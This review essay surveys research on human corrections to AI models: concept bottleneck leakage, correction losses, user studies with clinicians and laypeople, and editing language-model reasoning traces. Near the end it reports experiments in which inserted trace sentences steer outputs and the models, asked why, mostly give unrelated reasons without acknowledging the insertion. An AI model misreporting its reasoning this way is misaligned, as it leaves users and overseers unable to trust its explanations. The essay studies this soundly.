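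This harm arises because the corrected pair now stands for something different from what it stood for in training. The pair is not unfamiliar to f, since all four combinations of concept value and side bit are equally common in training. Flipping the side bit along with the concept would have given exactly the right answer.

Verghese and colleagues' theorem generalises the example. For any error rate, however small, and any amount of harm, however large, there is a task and a model in which localisation holds exactly, sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, and true corrections raise the expected squared error by more than that amount. For example, if p is 0.1% and b is 100, the side channel is only about 0.01 bits short of the one bit that sufficiency requires, but full correction raises the expected squared error from 0.001 to 10.

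Localisation can hold here because it compares amounts of information. The true concept provides one bit about the answer, and so does the model's concept value once the side bit is known. The amounts match even though the model's value is also used to recover the hidden factor.

The theorem shows that sufficiency and localisation are not enough to make corrections safe, but it doesn't refute Espinosa Zarlenga's broader argument that models can leak information and still respond well to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author of the theorem, had already written that no property of the concept values alone can guarantee a good response, because the response also depends on f.

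The example also does not show that training with L_int fails. Its answer predictor is suited to the model's own concept values, not to corrected ones. Training for the fully corrected case would penalise this, and the model could reduce the penalty to zero by storing U itself in the side channel.

The choice of squared error also matters. The model's answer is wrong with probability p both before and after correction, so its accuracy doesn't change, but the correction makes its mistakes larger. In a task like naming a sparrow, where one wrong species may be as bad as another, corrections would neither help nor harm this model.

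### How often partial corrections do harm, and how much

The loss L_int concerns only the state in which every concept is correct. A birdwatcher with 50 boxes will probably stop after a few, and L_int doesn't directly control what happens there. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty on each harmful step:

L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ_after − ℓ_before)],

where ℓ_before is the error on an example with some concepts already corrected, and ℓ_after is the error once one more is corrected. If the extra correction helps or changes nothing, the penalty is zero. If it raises the error, the penalty equals the rise.

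With many concepts there are too many possible steps to check, so the training procedure checks a few random ones for each batch of examples. The penalty can change f and the side channel but not the concept predictor, because otherwise training might reduce harmful steps by making the concept predictions worse.

To test both losses on birds, the researchers drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts and trained three models on each set: one with neither loss, one with L_int, and one with both. They then corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders and measured the average error on the test photographs after each correction.

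Without the L_int or L_mono training losses, correcting all 50 concepts made the models worse on average, with a mean endpoint harm of 0.0198. Training with L_int lowered the mean to −0.0019, so correcting every concept helped slightly, but 91.2% of correction orders still passed through at least one harmful state. Adding L_mono cut that share to 51.4%.

These percentages overstate the problem, because an order counted as harmful if the average error rose above its starting level by more than 0.00000001 at any intermediate point. The worst partial harm found in each set averaged 0.0054 with L_int alone and 0.0004 with both losses.

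The researchers measured error as log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right species. A rise of 0.0054 is equivalent to that probability falling from 50% to 49.7%, and a rise of 0.0004 is equivalent to it falling from 50% to 49.98%. These figures are averages, so individual photographs may have changed much more, with gains on some canceling losses on others.

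The benefit of full correction was just as small. Supplying the true values of all 50 concepts gave an endpoint harm of −0.0019, which is like raising the probability of the right species from 50% to 50.1%. For most purposes, the fourth premise fails here because the corrections hardly affected the output. The training losses made correcting these models safer but not much more useful.

Some of the harm may also have come from the crowdworkers' mistakes, since Verghese and colleagues used the original labels for each photograph. Their experiment on artificial data avoids this problem because they generated the true values themselves. In that experiment, 84% of correction orders were harmful without L_int or L_mono. L_int alone removed the endpoint harm but left partial harm, and adding L_mono reduced the worst partial harm by up to 99.7%. L_mono alone reduced endpoint harm less than L_int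 did.

In both experiments, models with less complete concepts tended to have more endpoint harm and more harmful orders. Whether a correction is safe therefore depends partly on concepts the user never sees. The random orders are unlike real use, since a radiologist would probably start with the features that look most suspicious.

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) try to fix the mismatch directly by updating the side channel after each correction. Their model learns how uncertainty about each concept is correlated with uncertainty about each side-channel value. If a side value tends to be higher when "striped chest" is higher, raising "striped chest" also raises that side value. The three-bit example lacked this step, and its note should have changed along with the concept.

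On birds with 22 concepts, this model was right 68.2% of the time before corrections, compared with 49.0% for a similar model without a side channel. Its accuracy rose above 90% once all the concepts were correct. Its training also included a version of L_int, which was essential when the side channel was large. With 500 side values and no such loss, corrections left accuracy almost unchanged, even though the model still updated the side channel. With the loss, the model responded strongly to corrections. Evidently, updating the side channel did not by itself stop f from relying on it and largely ignoring the concepts.

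### Inputs unlike the training data

Corrections should be especially valuable when an image is poor but a person can still read it, as with a noisy X-ray. Models with leakage can do badly on such images. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, added black and white specks to test images. Even after they corrected every concept, a concept embedding model was much less accurate on the speckled images than on clean ones.

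*Leakage poisoning* occurs when extra information that helps f on ordinary images misleads it on unusual ones and stays in the model after a correction. In a strict bottleneck, full correction gives f the same list of values whether the image is clean or speckled, so its accuracy is the same on both, though it may be low if the concept set is incomplete. Poisoning mainly limits how much corrections help, so it can be present even when they improve a model's answers.

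Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that, for any distribution of images, a corrected model should be at least as accurate as the best predictor that uses only the corrected concepts. If it is less accurate, the other information it uses about the image is reducing its accuracy more than improving it.

Their remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed list of numbers, the same for every image, plus an addition that depends on the image. The model multiplies the addition by 1 − H(p), where p is its probability that the concept is present and H(p) is the uncertainty of that prediction in bits. When p is 99%, the model keeps about 92% of the addition; at 90% it keeps about 53%, and at 50% none. Concept predictions tend to be less certain on unusual images, so the model relies more on the fixed lists for those images. Training also penalises errors f makes when given only the fixed lists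 and the true concepts, much as L_int does.

On speckled images, MixCEM usually met the minimum standard, and none of the other models designed for incomplete concept sets did. With corrections, it beat the concept embedding model by up to about 48% in an animal-recognition task with few concepts. Without corrections, specks on 5% of the pixels still reduced its accuracy on birds with an incomplete concept set from about 75% to 30%, and the concept embedding model's from 74% to 24%.

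MixCEM depends on the model becoming less certain when an image is unusual, so a confidently wrong model would keep most of the misleading addition. When the concept set was incomplete, corrections didn't always bring MixCEM back to the accuracy it had on clean images. If the specks also hide the bird's chest from the birdwatcher, she can't supply the correction that would help.

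## What happened when people corrected concepts themselves

In simulated corrections, the person notices every error and always knows the right value. In a few experiments, people have had to find the errors themselves, choose new values and judge the new answer. A failure of any of the five premises can spoil the result.

### Clinicians and blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, ran two experiments in which people could correct a model's concepts themselves. In one, 12 dermatology clinicians each judged whether ten photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A concept bottleneck model gave its diagnosis and values for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Each concept had a slider, and the diagnosis updated when a clinician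 moved it.

Seven of the twelve clinicians used the sliders, making 93 changes across 32 of the 120 photograph assessments. The concept values generally stayed as accurate or became more accurate, but the model's diagnoses stayed about as accurate after one to three changes and became less accurate after four or more. Although 44 of the changes switched a concept between present and absent, only 14 of the 93 altered the diagnosis.

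The model alone was right on 70% of these photographs, and the clinicians averaged 78%. Clinicians who used the sliders did about as well as those who didn't (78.6% and 78.0%). No clinicians worked without the model, so the experiment can't show whether the model helped them.

In the other experiment, 104 laypeople each played 15 games of blackjack, and a model advised them in all but the first. The model read the cards from a picture, predicted concepts such as the player's total and the dealer's first card, and recommended a move. One version recommended the best move 98.9% of the time. The researchers weakened another by training it on cards whose aces and sevens looked different, which cut its accuracy to 81.3%.

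Of the 52 players who could change concepts, 23 did. The strong model's recommendations got worse after their changes. Its concept values were already 99.8% accurate, so almost any lasting change would be a mistake. The weak model's recommendations stayed level or improved.

The players' own moves followed a similar pattern. The table leaves out the groups who also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the model.

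| What players had | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Recommendation and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Could change concepts but didn't | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Changed concepts | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Model alone, on test pictures | 98.9% | 81.3% |

With the weak model, players who changed concepts did better than those who left them alone, and slightly better than the model. But each group had only 13 players, and across the whole experiment the difference between players who made changes and those who didn't was not statistically significant. Players who saw the concepts but couldn't change them did significantly better than players who saw only the recommendation.

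### Signs of misplaced trust

Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often players agreed with the model. Players agreed with it on 77% of moves where they changed no concepts and 87% of moves where they changed at least one. Accuracy rose only with the weak model, so the researchers warn that corrections can lead to over-trust. A player might adjust the concepts until the model recommends the move she already favoured, then treat the recommendation as independent support.

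The evidence for this is thin. Players changed concepts on only about 60 moves, and the 87% figure includes matches with any recommendation the model gave during the move, even those produced by the player's own changes, so players who saw several recommendations had more chances to match one.

The clinicians' results have a similar problem. Clinicians agreed with the model's original diagnosis 82% of the time when they left the sliders alone and 66% of the time when they used them. The model was right 70% of the time, so Furby and colleagues conclude that using the sliders brought clinicians' trust closer to the model's actual accuracy. But clinicians who already doubt the diagnosis have more reason to use the sliders, which would produce the same difference even if using them had no effect on trust.

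Under-reliance was a larger problem with the strong blackjack model. Players agreed with it on 80% of moves, although it was right almost 99% of the time. Every group in the table would have done better by always following it.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran two much larger experiments, with 705 participants in total after exclusions. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people used the sparrow program. Each participant judged ten items with one of four levels of support. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of every ten, and anyone who always followed it would have scored 80%.

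| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |
| Model alone | 80% | 80% |

The fairest test of correction compares people who could change the concepts with people who could only see them, because participants didn't choose which group they joined. Being able to change the concepts added nothing for emails and one percentage point for sparrows, which was not statistically significant. Even the best groups beat the model by only three points.

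A comparison within the group that could make changes looks more favourable to corrections. With sparrows, people were right on 88% of the birds where they changed at least one concept and 79% of those where they changed none. With emails, the figures were 82% and 83%.

Participants chose when to make a change, so the sparrow result doesn't show that the changes caused the higher accuracy. A participant who studies a bird closely is more likely both to spot a wrong box and to name the species correctly. She might have done just as well if she had been unable to change the boxes.

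About a third of the people who could change concepts never did (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with sparrows). When Bogani and colleagues left these people out, accuracy in the sparrow group rose from 83% to 86%, significantly above the 79% of people who saw only the label. The researchers acknowledge that people who changed concepts may have been more motivated, but doubt that this fully explains the result, because the same exclusion did not produce a comparable improvement with emails.

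Their own regression tables weaken this defence. Leaving out people who did not use the boxes raised the group's odds of a right answer, relative to people without AI, by about 36% for sparrows and 24% for emails. Changing a concept in a particular email was not associated with a more accurate answer, so the rise for emails probably reflects the kind of person who used the boxes. Much of the rise for sparrows could have the same cause.

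Being able to change concepts may have helped people somewhat when the sparrow program's label was wrong. People who could change them were right on 60% of those birds. The published averages imply roughly 50% for people who could only see the concepts, 55% for those who saw only the label and 69% for those without AI. These differences were not statistically significant, but they suggest that a wrong label still misled some people who could have corrected the concepts behind it.

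Seeing a wrong concept can also lead someone to reject a right label. In an exploratory analysis of birds that the program labelled correctly, people who couldn't change the boxes tended to accept the label less often when more concepts were wrong. People who could change them showed no such tendency, perhaps because fixing a box and seeing the label stay the same reassured them. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.042), and the trend within each group was not significant.

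Participants never learned whether their answers or changes were right. Bogani and colleagues withheld this feedback partly because people often lack it in real decisions. Without it, a participant couldn't find out which boxes the program often got wrong, or that she was bad at recognising a crest. Feedback might have made her corrections more selective, but seeing the program fail might also have made her trust it too little.

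### How many changes fixed an error

Participants changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones for emails. For sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. They were clearly better than chance at finding errors, but they missed most of them. These rates imply that even people who used the boxes at least once left about half of the wrong sparrow concepts and two thirds of the wrong email concepts unchanged.

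A low rate of changing right concepts can still produce many new errors, because most concepts are right to begin with. If e is the share of concepts that are wrong, a the share of wrong ones people change and b the share of right ones they change, then the share of changes that fix an error is

a × e / [a × e + b × (1 − e)].

The result depends heavily on the error rate, e. The supplement to the experiments reports concept-detection accuracies that imply error rates of about 10% for emails and 39% for sparrows. Both were measured on test sets larger than the set of items participants saw, so the table also includes rates of one and two errors per six concepts.

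| Share of concepts that are wrong | Email changes that fix an error | Sparrow changes that fix an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 42% |
| 17% (one in six) | 33% | 57% |
| 33% (two in six) | 55% | 77% |
| 39% | 61% | 81% |

The true rate for emails was probably somewhat above 10%, because the researchers deliberately included more emails that the model misclassified. The 39% figure for sparrows is probably too high, because it comes from species-level labels. When the researchers checked the photographs themselves, they found no more than two wrong concepts for any bird that the program had labelled correctly.

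Changes make the list of concepts more accurate overall only if e is greater than b/(a + b), which is the disagreement condition applied to the cases where people made changes. The threshold is 29% for emails and 13% for sparrows. The sparrow changes therefore probably fixed more values than they made wrong, while the email changes may well have made more wrong than they fixed.

These shares also count what-if changes, which were not meant as corrections. If half of the changes to right email concepts were what-if changes, and all the changes to wrong ones were real corrections, the share of real corrections that fixed an error would rise from 21% to 35% at an error rate of 10%.

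Furby and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of change. They counted a change as an attempted correction if the person moved a slider only once for that case and set it close to one end. By this rule, 48 of the clinicians' 93 changes and 83 of the players' 243 were attempted corrections. Among players, the share was 13% with the strong blackjack model and 45% with the weak one, so they responded to whether there was something to fix. The rule can misclassify changes, since someone may move a slider to the end just to see what happens.

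The correct labels were also less certain for the emails. Before discussing their disagreements, two researchers agreed on 90% of the concept labels for the sparrow pictures but only 74% of those for the emails. Language models had produced the original email labels. Some people who changed a value labelled correct may have had a different, reasonable idea of what counts as time pressure.

### When people are unsure of a concept

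Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, examined what happens when people can express doubt about a concept, which the sparrow program's boxes don't allow. They asked 89 people to describe 28 features, such as wing colour and tail shape, in two bird photographs each. For each feature, participants selected the plausible options and dragged bars to show how probable each one was, giving 4,984 judgements in total.

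Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities roughly matched how often the options were right, but some were very poorly calibrated. Many of the probabilities were zeros for rare options that were easy to rule out, such as purple, which made participants look better calibrated than they were on harder questions. They tended to give unlikely options too little probability and likely ones too much.

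The researchers then entered these judgements into concept embedding models. Some uncertain judgements changed a model's prediction from the wrong species to the right one, while others did the reverse. This happened even when the researchers chose concepts knowing which would help most. Training models on uncertain labels reduced the problem but did not remove it.

The people who first labelled the bird photographs could mark an answer as "probably" right, but that word has to be converted to a number before a model can use it. Collins and colleagues found that their choice of number could greatly change the model's accuracy. Letting people set the number with a slider avoids this guess, but the answer predictor may not have been trained to handle a value such as 0.7.

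This experiment shows that honest and fairly accurate human judgements can make a model's answer worse. Participants never saw the model's output, so the experiment doesn't test whether people notice a model's errors or how they use its new answer. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier study with a similar result, in which different people identified very different concepts in the same material and a model did worse with their concepts than with its own.

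### Edits that did help

People's edits have worked better in recommendation systems. Furby and colleagues describe a system, based on concept bottleneck models, that used an editable list of the user's interests to suggest documents. Its recommendations improved by 20–47% after users edited the list. The users were 20 computer science researchers looking for papers, and a paper counted as relevant if they saved it.

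Each user was therefore the authority on the right answer. A researcher is less likely to be wrong about whether she is interested in machine translation than a birdwatcher is about a sparrow's chest. But it's unclear how much of the improvement came from editing concepts. A simpler system, which only let users exclude papers from the set used to generate recommendations, improved by 18–40%, and the difference between the two systems' improvements was not statistically significant. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a working recommendation service with an editable interest profile, in which users' edits take lasting precedence over the interests the system infers.

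Letting people control a model's input does not always help when answers can be checked against an outside standard. Furby and colleagues also describe an image-labelling study in which some participants could choose which parts of a picture the model focused on. These participants were right 72.7% of the time, compared with 73.6% for those who saw fixed predictions. People often agreed with the model whether it was right or wrong.

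Edits to the model itself have also worked. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) let users remove concepts that a model had wrongly learned to rely on. In an example from appliedAI's summary, every keyboard in the training pictures appears with a cat, so the model may treat a cat as evidence of a keyboard and fail on pictures without cats. All 30 users in the study improved the model with their edits. According to Furby and colleagues, removing the concepts users chose worked better than removing concepts at random and almost as well as fine-tuning the model.

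These edits avoid several difficulties of correcting concepts one photograph at a time. A person removing "cat" only needs to know that cats don't make something a keyboard, and doesn't have to check whether the model detected the cat correctly in each picture. That single decision improves the model's answers on many pictures. But the edit changes how the answer predictor uses a concept, so its success is little evidence of whether people can correct individual concept values. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra add a retraining step after experts remove unwanted concepts. They report better results than earlier retraining methods.

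### Why the results differ

Bogani and colleagues suggest that correction helps most when people find the task difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people use the controls. Their sparrow results fit this better than their email results. Participants reported the highest possible confidence in 25% of their email answers but 12% of their sparrow answers. People also generally agree more about whether a bird has a striped chest than about whether an email has an "operational tone".

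The experiments can't separate these explanations, because the sparrow task was both less familiar and based on clearer concepts. It also used pictures instead of text and a different concept predictor. Researchers would need to vary the clarity of the concepts and people's familiarity with the task one at a time, with everything else held fixed.

Corrections to the email model may also have failed to help because they could barely improve its accuracy. On 1,000 test emails, its answers were 92.3% accurate with its own concept values and about 93% accurate with the annotated ones, so even perfect corrections would have added less than one percentage point. The potential gain may have been larger on the emails that participants saw, since these included more of the model's mistakes, but the published results don't include that figure.

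When given the annotated values, the sparrow program identified the species correctly in all 59 test photographs. This overstates what a perfect observer could achieve, because the researchers chose six features on which the two species' labels differ. Still, the answer predictor used its concepts in the expected direction, so a birdwatcher who fixed an error would usually move the program towards the right answer.

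It is less clear why the clinicians' corrections did so little for the skin model. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model relied on different concepts from those the clinicians considered important. Leakage could also have reduced the benefit. The researchers didn't test either explanation.

The blackjack experiment tested the effect of model accuracy by giving different players a strong or weak version of the model, with the same game and concepts. Corrections improved the model's recommendations only in the weak version, which had more errors to fix. The concepts in blackjack are about as clear as concepts can be, so the strong version's results show that clear concepts are not enough for corrections to help. The groups were too small to show how inaccurate a model must be before corrections are worthwhile.

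## Correcting a language model's written reasoning

The sparrow program has six boxes, and a change to any of them goes into a fixed sum. A language model's reasoning trace can run to hundreds of sentences, and no fixed sum connects them to the answer. After someone edits a step, the model rewrites the rest of the trace, and it may build on the new step, reject it or ignore it. A correction therefore helps only if the person finds a wrong step and the model uses the replacement.

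### Telling right answers from wrong ones

People rarely look for errors in a model's written reasoning unless they suspect that the answer is wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether this reasoning helps people tell right answers from wrong ones when they can't solve the problem themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that shows its reasoning. Four of the eight answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. Five randomly assigned groups of 25 each saw different material alongside the answers.

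| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the model's full reasoning trace raised their acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The trace therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as arguments on both sides did. False trust, which the researchers measured as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47%, compared with 42% among those who saw the full trace. The researchers conclude that traces persuade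 people without informing them and that only arguments on both sides help them tell right from wrong, but these results support a milder conclusion.

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw the two-sided arguments. But each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers, so the gap between 47% and 54% is about seven judgements. People who saw the full trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and they are unlikely to correct an answer they accept.

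Participants judged answers less accurately when they thought the trace helped. When they rated a trace as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their verdicts were correct. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted 36%, and 67% of their verdicts were correct. A trace that is easy to follow can apparently make readers less critical of the answer.

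A larger experiment found no benefit from showing people the reasoning. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people answered ten logic questions of the kind used in American law school admissions, with an AI chat beside each question. People who saw only the AI's answers averaged 6.18 correct, those who also saw a summary of its reasoning averaged 6.11, and those who saw the full reasoning trace averaged 5.46.

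The low score for full traces is hard to interpret because that group differed in two other ways. Its members used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, while the others used GPT-5, and they had to press a button to reveal the model's final answer. The researchers chose questions on which both models scored five out of ten, which matched the models' accuracy but not other qualities, such as how clearly they write. The summary group is easier to compare with the answer-only group, since both used GPT-5. The summaries raised people's trust in the system but did not improve their scores.

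Anyone who always followed the AI would have scored five, so all three groups corrected more of its errors than they introduced. But they didn't know how well they had done. Each group guessed that it had about eight answers right, and people were only about five or six points more confident, on a 100-point scale, in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

### Finding the wrong step

A person correcting a trace also has to find where it went wrong. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 undergraduates to look for errors in four- to seven-step solutions to school maths problems. Each student checked ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error, such as a wrong calculation or a missing step. One group read plain text. The other three groups each used an interactive display,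 which showed the same steps as highlighted text, simplified computer code or a graph.

| Display | Correct verdicts | Located the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The students' scores for judging solutions right or wrong are weaker evidence of skill than they seem, because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, more than any group did. The study also provides little evidence of how often students call correct solutions wrong, because each student saw only one correct solution. The scores for locating the error are better evidence, since a student who guessed among four to seven steps would usually be wrong.

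It is less clear which feature of the displays helped. All three interactive versions placed the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the solution and gave each quantity its own colour, and the differences between the three were not statistically significant. The paper also reports identical test statistics for verdicts, error location and time, which looks like a copying mistake, so the reported significance of the overall differences is somewhat uncertain.

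Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, seem to have found the opposite. Their 50 participants located 95.5% of planted errors in ordinary step-by-step text and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct versions. When the model had first written a plan and then carried it out, participants located 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the correct versions. When it had split the problem into smaller problems, they located 90.5% but raised false alarms on 20.8%. Even so, the version with a plan received the most votes for overall favourite, 26% against 22% for ordinary steps.

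The two results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues kept the steps and changed their layout, whereas Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each version, so the model wrote different reasoning. A plan also gives the reader extra text to check against the steps that follow. Colour and layout can make a given set of steps easier to check, but adding structure to the reasoning itself may not.

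Lim and colleagues' percentages also rest on few judgements. Each participant checked six versions of one problem for errors, so there were at most 50 judgements per version, divided between correct and altered traces. A false-alarm rate of 7.7% could be two out of 26, and 20.8% could be five out of 24. A participant who worked out the problem from one version could also use what she learned on the next.

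### Traces with hundreds of steps

The solutions in these two experiments were much shorter than the traces that current models write. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, divided traces into steps of about a sentence each and found that one model, QwQ-32B, used an average of 456 steps on a competition maths problem. The undergraduates who read plain text took about 12 seconds per step. At that speed, someone would need about an hour and a half to check a trace of that length, and the steps in a competition problem are harder than those in school arithmetic.

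In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users what made long traces hard to diagnose. The users complained of length and repetition, and several could not trace a conclusion back to its premises once the model had revised its reasoning or switched approach. The users also read selectively. One checked the initial plan, another looked for key assumptions and results, and a third looked for places where the model repeated itself.

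In response, the researchers built ReasonDiag, which marks suspicious steps in red and links each step to the steps that depend on it. One participant, a mathematics student, used it on a 97-step calculation. She started from the final answer, followed the red links backwards and found a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Working backwards is better than reading from the top because it took her only through steps that lead to the answer.

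The program's suggestions need careful checking, though. On 13 traces that people had annotated sentence by sentence, its error detector caught 80% of the wrong sentences, but on average only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. The researchers accepted many false alarms so that the detector would miss fewer errors. A user prone to automation bias could accept these false alarms and change sentences that were right. The 16 people who tried ReasonDiag gave it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but there was no comparison group, so their ratings don't show that they found more errors than they would have by reading the text.

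Models that write long traces often comment on their own steps, such as "that seems straightforward" or "but I'm not sure". Reading these comments is a quicker way to find steps that may be wrong. Lee and colleagues found that 78% of steps with an approving comment were correct, compared with 66% of those with an uncertain comment and 46% of those with a negative one. Someone short of time could start with the steps that have uncertain or negative comments, though many of these may be correct.

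### What models do with an altered step

After a person finds and rewrites a step, the model may or may not use the new version. Researchers can test this without human participants by altering a trace and letting the model continue.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did this with nine models whose weights are public. They selected 600 maths problems that every model had solved, cut each model's trace at five points between 10% and 90% of its length, and made one of seven edits:

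- **Harmless edits:** adding a correct step written by another model, or paraphrasing the whole trace so far.
- **Noise:** inserting random characters, or a paragraph from Wikipedia.
- **Misleading edits:** adding a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of a train of thought on an unrelated topic.

The model then continued from the altered trace eight times, and the researchers counted it as robust on that problem if at least five attempts reached the right answer. By this standard, the models recovered from every kind of edit in most cases, often almost perfectly. The smallest model was the worst at recovering, and early edits did more damage than later ones. The results were broadly similar for 231 science problems and 326 logic problems.

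In one example of recovery, the problem asks for a two-digit number such that putting a 5 in front of it gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. When the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by nine, the model immediately wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the condition in the problem. When they inserted a correct step from another model instead, the model also wrote "Wait", but it tested the step on the number 23 and kept it. In this case, at least, the model checked the inserted text rather than simply rejecting whatever looked foreign.

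People who interrupt a trace with something irrelevant may still get the right answer, but they will wait longer for it because the model needs extra computing time to recover. After a paragraph from Wikipedia, the models' traces were at least 50% longer than the originals on average, and the smallest model's were more than seven times as long.

Paraphrasing reduced accuracy on the maths problems more consistently than any other edit, including the false statements, even though the paraphrases kept the meaning. The researchers checked the meaning by comparing 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand. Accuracy likely fell because paraphrasing removed expressions of doubt. About 15% of sentences in ordinary traces expressed doubt about earlier reasoning, compared with about 7% in the paraphrased text. The models continued in the same assured style, expressing doubt in about 8% of sentences.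 Seven of the nine models also wrote traces that were 22% to 62% shorter.

Someone who edits a trace in her own words may remove the words that would have led the model to look again, for example by changing "the chest looks plain, but let me check the streaks again" to "the chest is plain". The danger is smaller in practice than in the experiment, because most people would rewrite only a sentence or two, while the experiment's paraphrase covered the entire trace up to the cut.

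Adding the word "Wait" after an edit had the reverse effect in the logic problems. It raised robustness by about 20 points when the edit was an unrelated train of thought near the beginning. It raised robustness by less than one point when the edit was a wrong step, probably because the models already recovered from most wrong steps.

### When an inserted thought changes the answer

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that other models followed inserted text most of the time. They used 50 requests, such as "list the five greatest scientists of the 20th century", and each had one item that the models included in over 99% of ordinary responses (Einstein, in this example). They then inserted a sentence into the trace giving a reason to leave that item out. Some reasons were mild, such as pseudo-scientific groups having misused Einstein's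 name, and others were absurd, such as a declared hatred of humans.

Three models produced 45,000 responses in the experiment, 15,000 of them without an inserted sentence. When the sentence was inserted, the expected item appeared in only 7% to 44% of responses, depending on the model and the kind of reason.

These results conflict less with the maths experiment than they seem to, because the tasks differ. In a maths problem, the model can check an inserted step against the question, and a false step will usually conflict with it. A request to name great scientists has no single right answer, so a decision to leave out Einstein doesn't conflict with it. The inserted sentence also directly determines part of the output, whereas a wrong step in a calculation affects the answer only through the steps that follow it.

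Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested cases between these extremes. They took correct reasoning by three fairly small models, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer.

| Task | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
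| Exam questions in many subjects | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

In Gemma and Llama, errors spread more on tasks where the model was less accurate without any edit. Errors spread much less overall in the third model, which was trained specifically for reasoning, and it did not follow this pattern closely.

The researchers edited numbers in the school maths problems and mostly verbal claims in the others, so the kind of edit could have caused the difference. To rule this out, they also changed numbers in harder arithmetic problems. Gemma then reached a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% in school maths.

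Some of the figures for hard tasks are probably too high, because the automatic scoring sometimes marked right answers as wrong. Two people rechecked a random sample of Gemma's responses and put the rate for hard reasoning tasks at 24%, compared with 44% in the original scoring. They found 15% for exam questions and none for school maths. The three types of task still rank in the same order, but the differences between them are smaller.

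The position of the edit also mattered here. Across Gemma's tasks, errors a quarter of the way through, which had more steps left to affect, spread in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through.

Together, the three experiments suggest that a model is most likely to follow an inserted step when it can do little to check that step independently. In school maths, it can usually work out the answer again, whatever the trace contains. It relies more on what is already written when a problem is near the limit of its ability, and it may have nothing to check the step against when the question is a matter of taste.

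On easy tasks, a person's edit to the model's reasoning will probably not change the answer, but the model rarely needs correcting there. On hard tasks, the edit is more likely to change the answer, so a correct edit helps more and a mistaken one does more harm. Problems that are hard for the model are often hard for the person too, so the model is most likely to follow her on the problems she is most likely to get wrong. Correction works best on problems that are hard for the model but easy for the person, as when a model struggles with a bird's markings that a birdwatcher can see at a glance.

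She also can't find out whether the edit mattered by asking the model. When Hao and colleagues asked why the expected item was missing, the models usually gave an unrelated reason. The three models acknowledged the inserted sentence in 1%, 5% and 18% of responses when its reason was absurd, and in 14%, 35% and 71% when it was mild. A more reliable check is to run the model again without the edit and compare the answers, preferably several times, because its answers can vary from run to run.

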